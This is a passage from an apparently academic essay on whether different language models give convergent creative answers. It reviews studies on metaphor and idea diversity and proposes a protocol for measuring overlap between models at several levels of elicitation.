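Schaeffer and colleagues came closest to such a test. They gave 15 models five reworded requests for metaphors on 12 topics. One request was to write as a poet known for startling images, and another was to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of each model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9 on average. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in.

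To compare the models, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each model's answers and measured how widely the 15 averages spread. With the prompt, the effective rank of these averages rose only from 6.47 to 8.14, and the typical distance between them did not increase. The prompt made each model's answers more varied, but there was little sign that it made the models differ more from one another.

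Average embeddings are a poor measure of reach, though. The river pair would have nearly identical averages despite sharing only one image, and the ten-image pair would have very different averages despite sharing all ten. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the reworded requests lowered quality. When they had a language model sort the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

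*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on design problems, using 25 prompts that asked for lists of ideas. Some prompts drew on methods that designers use to get past obvious solutions. Others told the model to sort its first ideas into categories and then look outside those categories. The ideas became more novel, but the paper reports that the five models' solutions remained alike and leaned heavily towards digital technology. It supports this with charts of embedding distances and common keywords, but does not give the change in similarity between models from the plain prompts to the others. The models also listed different numbers of ideas, from about 9 per request for Llama to 20 for Grok, which makes it hard to compare how varied their ideas were.

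A sharp drop in repetition within each model does not show whether different models still resemble one another. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde tested ways to stop 20 models from reusing the same character names. With their best method, the chance that two characters from the same model shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Banning the most common names was less effective because the models began to overuse other names. The researchers did not measure whether different models moved to the same new names, but they could do so with a small change to their method, by drawing the two characters from different models.

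### A test protocol

A better test would compare the same models at several levels of elicitation. The tester would start with a direct request at each company's default settings, then change the decoder, then change the prompt, and finally lightly retrain the models on unrelated tasks where their weights are available. Reporting each level separately would show whether the models become more similar, less similar or neither as their rarer answers appear.

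**Budgets.** Each model should produce the same number of answers at each level. With 1,000 answers per question, a tester has at least a 95% chance of seeing any given answer with a probability of 0.3% or more. If a prompt asks for a list, the tester should count ideas, not requests, since a model that writes 20 ideas at a time would otherwise have twice the budget of one that writes 10.

A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so each model should get its own best prompt. The tester would give every model the same candidate prompts, including plain lists, Verbalized Sampling and random strings, and choose for each model the one that produces the most distinct valid answers on a separate set of questions. Choosing the prompts that make the models look most different from each other would bias the test against finding convergence. The candidates should contain no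 sample answers, because the models could all copy them.

Even a prompt without examples can add content. If every model is told to write as a poet who loves startling images, they may become more alike because they are all imitating the same kind of poet. Using several prompts and checking whether the overlap persists would reduce this risk.

Bad answers can make models look more different than they are, so a test should compare only valid ones. Jiang and colleagues did not study quality, and Schaeffer and colleagues left it unresolved. If one model gives 950 valid answers in 1,000 attempts and another gives 600, the tester should compare the 600 with a random 600 of the 950 and also report the original counts. The same quality threshold should apply to every model and at every level.

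To compare two models' answers, the tester should sort the valid ones into distinct ideas, then report both the shared probability and the share of each model's ideas that the other also produced. Embedding distances would still be useful for comparison with earlier work. The tester should label stories by emotional arc and type of opening as well as subject, because surface measures can miss repeated story patterns.

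Errors in automatic matching add up as more ideas are compared. Liu and colleagues' classifier, which judges whether two answers mean the same thing, agreed with people on 88% of 100 answer pairs from Infinity-Chat. Suppose a classifier wrongly matches 2% of pairs whose ideas differ. An idea that another model never produced would then have a 64% chance of at least one false match when compared with 50 of that model's ideas. People would need to check a sample of the matches, especially those involving rare ideas.

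Each model also needs to be compared with itself, because two samples from one model don't overlap completely. In the ten-image pair, two sets of 50 answers from one model contain about 6.7 distinct images on average and share about 2.4 of them, an overlap of 36%. Two sets from the two different models contain about 7.1 and share 2.0, an overlap of 28%. That is close to a single model's overlap with itself, although it would look low without the comparison.

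With open models, if model A's answers include an image that model B's never do, the tester can also compute the probability that B assigns to A's exact sentence. A high enough probability shows that B can produce the image, but a low one is only weak evidence that it can't, because B might express the same image in thousands of other ways.

People should answer the same questions as the models, with the same length limits, and their ideas should be sorted by the same rules. Each participant should give several answers, so that the tester can separate variety within a person from variety between people. Wenger and Kenett treat each model as one person, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ask a model or a colleague for ideas. But two large groups of people would share far more ideas than two individuals would, and a model that has learned from millions of writers may be more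 like a group. A complete test would compare models with both individuals and groups.

Collecting human answers has become difficult because participants may use chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but discarded it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspected bots from their online sample and compared the rest with in-person results from before chatbots became common. The two sets had roughly similar variety. Supervised sessions or older data would be safer, although models may have been trained on the older data.

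### Defaults or reach?

Most people ask an assistant a question directly and read the first answer, so the case for measuring defaults is strong. Jiang and colleagues worry that repeated exposure to similar answers will make people's own thinking more uniform. That effect would depend on what people read. If a million people ask for a metaphor about time, an image with a probability of one in 10,000 will reach about 100 of them, while most of the others will read about a river. Someone who switches to a second assistant for a fresh idea will get little help if both usually give the same answer, even if the second could have given a different one.

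Users who have never heard of an argument are also unlikely to write a prompt that elicits it. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that decoder settings put much of the burden on users, so they want training to preserve variety by default.

However, defaults can change without any change to the model. A company can rewrite its system prompt, or reword requests before they reach the model, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. Similar defaults therefore partly reflect how products are set up at a particular time. They are weak evidence that models know the same things, represent the world the same way or lack the same points of view. Fortier and colleagues found that base models settle on preferred metaphors when prompted to answer like an assistant. Even if two models have the same favourite metaphor, their alternatives may differ.

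The answers that each model can produce besides its most common one also affect the choice of remedy. If two models share a most common answer but have different alternatives, better prompts could make their answers differ. If they also share the alternatives, better prompts would make each model more varied, but anyone who needs ideas that neither model can produce would have to use another source or train a model on different material.

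Reach can be too generous a standard, though. With no limit on attempts, all models would count as identical, and a very large limit has little to do with ordinary use.

The right level of elicitation depends on the claim. To test a claim about how assistants affect culture, one should use the products as people use them, including their system prompts. A claim about what models know or can represent requires the strongest elicitation that does not supply the answers. Developers who combine several models to produce varied training data fall in between because they control the prompts but have a limited budget. They should measure how much the models overlap on the prompts they plan to use, with the number of answers they plan to collect.
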